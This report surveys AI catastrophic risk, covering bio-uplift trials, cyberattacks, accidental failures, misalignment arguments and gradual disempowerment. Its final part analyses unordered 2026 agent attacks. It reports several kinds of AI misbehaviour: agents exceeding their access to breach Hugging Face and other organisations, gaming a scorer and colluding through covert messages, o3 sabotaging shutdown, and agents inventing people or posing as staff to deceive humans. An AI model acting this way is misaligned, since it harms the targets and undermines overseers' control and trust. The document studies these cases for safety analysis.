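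The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials from outside, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But it may also understate what AI can do. A determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better than the LLM group, two in five of whom never uploaded a picture of their work.

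Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discussed the results in a post published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He writes that they surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. He also warns that the trial covers only one kind of danger, novices doing laboratory work, and wants new trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on training models.

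### Why newer models might do better

The novices may have failed partly because the LLMs gave them bad advice, not just because they were clumsy in the laboratory, so a better chatbot might have helped them more. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the LLMs often gave answers that looked plausible but were wrong. In November 2026, the research organisations SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' chats, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It found that incorrect advice was frequent and that models from 2026 were more accurate.

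This makes the trial weaker evidence about current AI. Better advice might have helped some of the novices who failed, though nobody knows how many. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which suggests that they also needed to see how the work was done.

No randomized laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published as of November 2026. The closest studies involved no laboratory work. In April, for example, Anthropic ran uplift trials with Mythos Preview that tested written plans and protocols, which people can get right without being able to carry them out.

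### What AI offers to experts

Not every attacker would be a novice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, considers a well-resourced team trying to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for replacing the rare specialists such a team would need, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

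Some of the strongest evidence came from a peaceful exercise in protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert on LLMs, worked for 16 hours. Three of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the teams without a specialist produced better plans than any team with one, which suggests that the model made up for the missing knowledge. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

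These numbers are small, and the graders had to estimate the time saved because no team worked without AI. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. In a separate exercise, five teams of three people used the model to plan catastrophic biological attacks. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. They found the model least helpful for acquiring and producing the pathogen, which fits Olvera's view that physical work is the main obstacle.

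Anthropic also found that the model was too optimistic, tended to propose complicated designs rather than simple ones and sometimes made serious mistakes. An expert may notice such mistakes when a novice would miss them. In the company's chemical tests, the model was more useful to people who knew more. Anthropic's findings are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, because AI could give trained teams substantial help while doing little for amateurs.

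Anthropic was assessing its own product and had incentives both to overstate and to understate its abilities. A powerful model attracts customers, but admitting that the model had crossed the threshold would have meant stricter precautions. The company released a public version, Fable 5, that blocks dangerous biological requests, and gave only vetted partners access to Mythos 5. It thinks a determined and well-resourced state could still have a significant chance of using the model's abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model, but doubts that states are making this a priority. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

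### How much AI might raise the yearly risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The question's wording covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

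In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent, or about one every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent, or about one every 67 years, on the assumption that AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Given the latest test scores, AI appears to have at least one of these abilities already.

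The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the increase. In the institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate fell to about 0.4 percent with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong protections on closed AI models. Unlike protections on closed models, screening also works against someone who uses an open-weight model. RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, which also reports that Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab.

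Nobody can check these estimates against experience, because it would take centuries to tell a yearly risk of 0.3 percent from one of 1.5 percent. The experts also made them before the laboratory trial's results came out. The estimates are best read as a record of what informed people believed in 2025.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, estimates the risk from lone attackers by assuming that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which the report values at about $100 billion. The figures imply that such an epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average.

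GovAI's blackout would also cost $100 billion, but a blackout of that size would have to happen every year to match the expected annual cost in the biological model. However, the laboratory trial is evidence that the model's assumption did not hold for mid-2025 AI. A rough calculation from the trial's results suggests that AI increased the share of novices who completed the core tasks by at most seven percentage points, and those tasks were easier than making influenza. Whether 2026 models could produce a ten-point increase is unknown.

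### The sceptics' case

Bioterrorism has been very rare. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts one fatal attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make a working biological weapon and turned to a nerve agent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a February 2026 survey of the debate, explains that people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the skills to do it with biological weapons.

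That record is reassuring about small attacks, which would have happened more often if they were easy and attractive. It is weaker evidence about rare disasters. If the yearly risk were 0.3 percent, there would be an 87 percent chance of 45 years without one, and at 1.5 percent the chance would still be about half. The record is also a poor guide to what happens when knowledge becomes easier to get. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME that a lack of expertise was a major reason earlier attempts failed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that skill and murderous intent rarely go together, but worries that AI will give the skill to people who have the intent. He writes that if enough people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

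Olvera doubts that AI will make bioterrorism easy. If an attack has seven steps and each has a 50 percent chance of success, the attack succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Making one step certain raises this to only 1.6 percent. But if AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50 to 70 percent, the overall chance would rise to about 8 percent, a tenfold increase. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many of the physical steps AI can improve, and the trial provides only rough evidence on a few of them.

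In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic would destroy humanity's future within a century at one in 30. He worries that as biotechnology becomes cheaper, more people will be able to use it, eventually including someone who wants to kill everyone. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that the evidence does not support so high a figure. Past pandemics and laboratory leaks show that disease can do terrible harm, but far less than it would take to end humanity.

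Critics have replied that future pathogens could be far deadlier than COVID-19, and that Thorstad cites only a few groups of researchers to show that most experts are sceptical. His argument is still a good reason to distrust precise estimates of extinction. It is weaker against the forecasts above, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about 80,000 times fewer than extinction would. Someone could agree with Thorstad about extinction and still think a 1.5 percent yearly risk justifies expensive precautions.

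Other sceptics have focused on AI itself. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) reviewed the research, found much of it speculative or weak in its methods, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. The laboratory trial was the kind of study this research lacked, and its main result was closer to the paper's conclusion than to the forecasters' predictions. But the paper covered models that are now two years old, and Anthropic no longer claims that its best model offers little help.

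### Practice, warning and deterrence

Hackers can test a method on a small utility, see what happens and use it again elsewhere, as the 2026 attacks on water systems and refrigerators suggest. These tests also give defenders a warning. Someone planning to release a contagious pathogen has no comparable way to rehearse, since a small outbreak could alert health authorities or turn into a large one. Defenders might therefore see no clear sign of a capable attacker until the attack itself.

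AISI can run an AI model through a whole simulated cyberattack, but nobody can safely or ethically test whether a model helps people cause an epidemic, so researchers use written exams, desk exercises and harmless viruses instead. AI agents have already carried out cyberattacks without orders. In October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an agent had started a biological weapons project by itself.

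Governments have more reason to avoid contagious weapons than cyberattacks, because the disease could spread to their own people. That risk does not deter someone who wants to kill everyone. Investigators may also struggle to identify who was responsible. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax letters case, and he died before he could be tried.

The table uses COVID-19 to show the possible scale of a severe pandemic. In 2022, the International Monetary Fund estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. An attack with a less contagious pathogen might do a tiny fraction of that damage.

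| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Attack with a contagious pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Very few confirmed so far; perhaps 5,000 to 14,000 in GovAI's blackout | No modern mass-casualty case; millions in a severe pandemic |
| Money | More than $10 billion for NotPetya; $100 billion for GovAI's blackout | Trillions of dollars in a severe pandemic |
| Capable actors | Many groups for small attacks; probably a few states for the largest | Probably a few states and perhaps some expert teams; few if any lone novices |
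| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation restrains states, but less so in wartime | States also risk infecting their own people; people who want mass death are very hard to deter |
| Practice through small attacks | Easy and already common | Difficult and likely to attract attention |
| Visibility of progress | Frequent incidents and realistic simulations | Few incidents and only indirect tests |
| Recovery | Usually hours to weeks, with most equipment intact | Months or years, and the disease may never disappear |

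## How could AI cause a catastrophe that nobody intended?

Cyberwar and bioterrorism start with somebody who wants to do harm, but large computer failures can also happen by accident. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It was one of the most expensive computer failures on record, and it involved no attacker or AI agent.

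### One fault in many places

CrowdStrike's software looks for signs of hacking, and it runs so deep inside Windows that when it crashes, the whole computer crashes. An update made it look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and CrowdStrike's automatic checks missed the mistake. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that already had it crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states stopped working.

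The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Its chief executive put the worldwide loss at about $15 billion. NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack so far, cost more than $10 billion, so a mistake in one file did damage on a similar scale. The comparison is rough because the estimates use different methods.

The fault was expensive because so many organisations shared the software. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1 percent chance of a computer failure on any given day. If they all run different software, an average of one hospital fails each day, and the others can take its patients. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in 13 million. If they all depend on one program with a 1 percent chance of failing each day, the average is still one hospital a day, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100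 fail together.

AI could make this kind of dependence more common, since many companies build their products on models from a few developers. A faulty model may also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because it keeps running but makes worse decisions. If dozens of power companies used the same model to forecast demand, and an update made it underestimate demand in a heatwave, they would all run short at the same time and have no power to spare for one another.

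But an accident has no attacker to keep it going, unlike GovAI's week-long blackout. Once engineers find the fault in a bad update, they can fix it everywhere. Developers can also try an update on a few customers first, as CrowdStrike has done since the crash. Such an accident could easily cost billions of dollars, but it would be unlikely to kill millions of people unless the faulty system controlled something like a weapon or a pathogen laboratory.

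### From an imperfect measure to a loss of control

The argument that misalignment could end in catastrophe has several steps, and the evidence gets thinner as it goes on.

An unintended catastrophe could begin with how an AI system is trained. Developers can't write down everything they want from the system, so they train it on something they can score, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. A high score usually means the system did what the developers wanted, but training rewards the high score even when it didn't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls it specification gaming when a system technically follows its instructions but defeats their purpose. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled, hitting the same few targets and repeatedly catching fire. It never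 finished the race but still outscored human players.

Researchers have seen this many times, including in recent models. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites METR's finding that AI systems sometimes cheat to get artificially high scores on tests. The playbook comes from Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

An AI system may also learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. It still played skilfully, but it had apparently learned to reach the end of the level rather than to collect the coin.

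It is harder to establish that a large language model has a stable unwanted goal. Researchers cannot look up a model's goals, so they infer them from its behaviour, and a model that cheats on one test may have no lasting goal at all. The claim that bad behaviour comes from a stable goal therefore rests partly on observation and partly on inference.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two philosophical claims usually used to argue that greater intelligence need not make an AI system do what its makers meant. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable system could understand what people want and still pursue something else. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. In Nick Bostrom's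 thought experiment, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might turn it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

The agent with the maintenance backlog is a smaller example. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of finishing by the end of the month with its present access, a 95 percent chance with control of the whole network, and no chance if somebody switches it off. It has a reason to get more access and avoid being switched off, even though it doesn't value power or survival for their own sake. The three options would rank in the same order for almost any other job.

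This shows what would be useful to such an agent, not what it will do. An agent would accept being switched off if it gave enough weight to its owner's instructions or didn't plan that far ahead. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have also objected that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system with the broad intelligence needed to overpower humanity could presumably think about whether its goals were worth pursuing, while a system that can only find means to a fixed end may not be able to overpower humanity. Defenders of the argument can answer that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give a system any reason to change it.

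Experiments on whether AI models resist being shut down have been suggestive but hard to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in seven. Two Google DeepMind researchers then repeated the test with an instruction that made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the model complied. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more.

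The evidence that agents gain access is stronger, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to. The attack was real, but people eventually stopped it.

The last step, in which a misaligned system defeats every attempt to stop it, is still an inference. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the panel behind the International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The panel published its report in February 2026, before the summer's attacks, which are relevant to at least some of these abilities.

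### When everyone is under the same pressure

Structural failure can happen even when every AI system works properly and follows instructions. Suppose two rival companies each earn $10 million a year while their staff check their AI systems' decisions. If one company drops the checks, it becomes faster and cheaper, so it earns $14 million and its rival only $4 million. If both drop them, each earns $7 million.

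Each company earns more without the checks on its AI, whatever the other does: $14 million instead of $10 million if the other keeps its checks, and $7 million instead of $4 million if the other drops them. So both drop the checks and earn $7 million, although both would have preferred to keep them and earn $10 million. A rule that bound both companies would help, but only if each could tell whether the other was obeying it.

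States face a similar problem with more at stake. Suppose one government lets an AI system respond automatically to intrusions because it fears that people would react too slowly. The system mistakes a spying operation for the start of an attack and disables the servers it came from. The other government's system treats this as an attack and hits back harder. Before officials on either side understand what has happened, both countries have suffered real damage and each believes the other started it.

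Human delay has prevented disaster before. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a false alarm. An automated system that followed the rules might have passed the warning on as genuine.

RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* argues that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis procedures reduce the risk further. These are good reasons to doubt that one software error would lead to a world war. They are less reassuring over the long term, because competition gives governments a reason to weaken human oversight.

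### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a single terrible event. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her examples include disinformation, mass surveillance, job losses and cyberattacks, which people usually treat as social problems separate from existential risk.

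GovAI's blackout example shows how this might work. A healthy country would probably recover from a week without power. The same blackout could do far more harm if years of convincing AI fakes had taught people to ignore emergency warnings, utilities had replaced most of the engineers who could operate the grid by hand, and the government was too distrusted to ration fuel. If hackers caused the blackout, investigators might classify the catastrophe as misuse, even though most of what made it catastrophic happened earlier and unintentionally.

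The accumulative hypothesis requires damage to build up faster than societies repair it. Countries recover from disasters and sometimes come out better prepared, as Ukraine's power companies did. Kasirzadeh also doesn't say where the critical threshold lies, which makes the hypothesis hard to test before the collapse it predicts happens.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process that may not need a triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, workers receive around 60 percent of national income and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them, and states need people to pay taxes. If AI systems did nearly all the work better and more cheaply, that dependence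 would disappear, and people would lose much of the influence it gives them.

Several pressures favor handing work and decisions to AI. A company that requires human approval may lose to a competitor that doesn't. A trained AI system can be copied for the cost of the computing, whereas each new human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. And once people expect a job to be automated, they have less reason to learn it, so fewer people are able to do it.

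Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or government payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford basic necessities even though the economy looks rich. The second outcome could lead to human extinction without any AI system plotting against humanity. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't prevent it, because the owners also face competitive pressure.

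People could vote to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians. Oil-rich countries provide some evidence about what might happen, because their governments, like those in an economy where AI does most of the work, depend less on taxing citizens' labor. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are already in place.

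*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both theories for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is more plausible for gradual disempowerment, in which the economy may boom, than for the accumulative hypothesis. AI development depends on chip factories, electricity and international trade, so a society in serious decline might stop producing better AI long before it collapsed.

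### What a loss of control might cost

These arguments are fairly abstract. Stix and colleagues tried to find out what kind of damage people mean when they talk about loss of control. They reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were specific enough to estimate a cost. They then sorted events into three degrees.

| Degree | Meaning | Examples |
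|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to stop, costing less than about $1.4 billion | A coding system deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing; OpenAI's Operator bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that is difficult but possible to contain | Eight of the 12 scenarios, the cheapest costing about $30 billion |
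| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to the whole of humanity | Four of the 12 scenarios, all ending in extinction, with costs of up to $550 trillion |

The two deviations are real events, but all 12 scenarios are hypothetical. The $1.4 billion boundary is the threshold, adjusted for inflation, that the US government set in 2011 for counting a cyberattack on data as a national event. CrowdStrike's update cost several times that much, so an ordinary software fault can already exceed it. The cheapest scenario would cost about three times as much as NotPetya.

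Five of the eight bounded scenarios do harm by much the same means as cyberwar and bioterrorism. Two of these involve disrupted infrastructure, two involve engineered pandemics and one involves a cybersecurity incident. The other three scenarios involve war, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. This mix is weak evidence about what is likely, because writers may have borrowed dangers they already knew, and Stix and colleagues don't estimate any probabilities.

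One scenario, CyberChain Reaction, begins with an AI system locking human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists and recovery is slow. To the victims, this would look much like a cyberattack.

The cost estimates are crude. Half come from earlier studies of similar events, and the researchers roughly calculated the rest. They meant to measure severity and persistence separately but used the same dollar figure for both, so their graph effectively has only one dimension. Money is also a poor measure of extinction. Divided among about eight billion people, $550 trillion is less than $70,000 each, compared with the $13 million that American regulators use as the value of one life.

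Stix and colleagues also expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Misalignment or a malfunction could then trigger that loss of control, so solving misalignment would not remove the danger. They think society would be very unlikely to avoid a serious threat forever. For example, if the chance of a trigger were 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63 percent. The yearly chance might fall, though, if people learn from smaller failures.

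### A weapon that escapes its owner

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) think AI safety researchers have been too vague about how a loss of control would do damage. In their scenario, a government builds an AI agent that can plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself. The government would probably design it to attack power, water and fuel supplies, because threatening those gives leverage over other countries. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership.

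Rival states have a reason to deploy AI cyberattack agents before testing them properly. An agent might then escape during development or spread further than planned in an attack. An out-of-control robot tank would soon run out of fuel and ammunition, but a software agent could copy itself to computers in many countries. Shutting down one data centre then wouldn't stop it, and defenders might never be sure they had found every copy.

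NotPetya, a self-spreading program used as a weapon against Ukraine in 2017, is a partial precedent because it did most of its damage elsewhere. Dubber and Lazar estimate that NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program from that year, together did more than $14 billion of damage, though neither could plan or adapt.

They consider the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision, and answer that computer networks are easier to understand than a battlefield because data travels in standard, labelled formats. This is a convincing argument that an agent could spread from one office network to another, but a less convincing one that it could do lasting damage to a power station.

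Another objection is that large AI models are difficult to hide. Dubber and Lazar point out that hackers have stolen hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without anyone noticing in time. They admit that an agent would run slowly and unreliably if its model were split across distant computers, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

In 2025, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they thought the technology was weakest at planning and directing a whole operation. That is less of an obstacle now that Mythos Preview has succeeded in AISI's simulations. We can still only guess whether an escaped agent could survive a worldwide effort to remove it.

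The scenario also falls between misuse and unintended catastrophe. The government intends to build a weapon and perhaps to use it, but it doesn't intend the weapon to attack everyone, including its own citizens. A treaty might prevent this, although Dubber and Lazar doubt that anyone could verify compliance. They recommend keeping manual controls and separating infrastructure networks from one another, which would also help against ordinary hackers.

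### What would extinction require?

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They studied only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

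They concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. They found a pandemic more plausible. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would also leave survivors, but some industrial gases trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

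According to Vermeer, to cause human extinction an AI would need to have that objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep going without people. He says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but he thinks someone might unintentionally create an AI that meets all four conditions. His conclusion therefore rules out a CrowdStrike-style failure as a cause of extinction but leaves misalignment possible.

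The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI wouldn't need to hurry once humans had permanently lost control. This weakens Vermeer's point that isolated survivors would be hard to reach. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control and can maintain its own power stations and chip factories, which is much of what RAND considered difficult.

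Kulveit and colleagues would probably dispute Vermeer's first requirement. In their account, AI-run businesses could take the resources people need to survive, and people could die out without any AI aiming at extinction. AI systems would still have to control most of the physical economy and run it without human workers.

A catastrophe short of extinction would require much less. RAND's nuclear scenario could kill billions of people without causing extinction. To cause a large blackout, a misaligned agent would need access to enough of the grid and time to act before operators cut it off. It wouldn't need to want anyone dead or be able to outlast humanity. Power companies may grant some of that access to save money. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which would let the maintenance agent schedule repairs but not switch off substations.

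## What do the unordered attacks by AI agents in 2026 show?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Companies and governments have since reported several similar cases, so there is now evidence about how an AI system can cause harm that no human wanted. Most of this evidence comes from tests of hacking ability, and people disagree about how much such tests show.

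### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to see the models' full ability.

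Many of the tasks may be impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its tests. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among the unsolved 198.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

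OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had got the flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

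On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of other agents dropped their own projects to join the attack. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already been using the message board for at least four hours.

Most of the agents seem to have wanted to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had shown an interest in the scorer, 89 hoped for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. (An agent could have several motives.) Many joined in the hope of finding something useful at Hugging Face, with no clear idea why it would be there.

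The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). METR found that such doubts very rarely stopped an agent.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took login details for several internal systems, read a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. On the way, they broke into a third party's application on a cloud service. Separately, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

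Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

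Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. In May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. In late June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but they decided not to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal system, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

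OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though METR doesn't think the removals hid anything important to its conclusions. The agreed questions did not include how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not have time to check the figures on motives carefully.

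### Other attacks that nobody ordered

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three real organisations over six runs. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access. But the models did have internet access, because Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

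The three models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

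AISI, the British government's testing body, found a similar problem in July, although it had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to hack simulated networks. In ten of them, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

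In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

Three more cases appear in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which covers events up to late October. The table covers the same questions for each case.

| Case | What happened | Did a human want an attack? | Did the agents pursue something their developers did not want? | Did human error make it possible? |
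|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | About 700 agents broke in and took login details, code and some data | Only on test software | Yes, they tried to cheat and knew the target was off limits | Yes, isolation failed and staff missed warnings |
| Anthropic, from April | Claude models breached three organisations | Only on fictional targets | Partly, since they mostly thought the targets were simulated, but one model carried on after realising they were not | Yes, the internet connection was open by mistake |
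| Google, May | Gemini hacked three companies, in one case by guessing passwords | Only as part of a test | Not established | Not established |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June | An OpenAI agent got into a site with aggregate health data, but no personal information | No sign of it | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Not established |
| Meta, disclosed in August | A model got onto the internet and hacked another company | Only as part of a test | Not established | Yes, a test was set up wrongly |
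| AISI, July | Agents took 19 unapproved actions, with no known harm | Only on simulated networks | Yes, they tried to deceive real people | Partly, since internet access was deliberate but monitoring and instructions were inadequate |

The seven breaches in the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases are not seven independent pieces of evidence, because Irregular ran the tests in all three cases. Its spokesperson also said Meta's problem was one Anthropic had already disclosed.

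Another case came to light in November. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had told agents to get the official answers to maths problems that did not exist, and had repeatedly ordered them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of the agents started probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the maths test. They looked for administrators' login details, and some posed as Epoch AI staff, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Nobody had told the agents to hack anything, but the researchers had given them an impossible task to see how far they would go.

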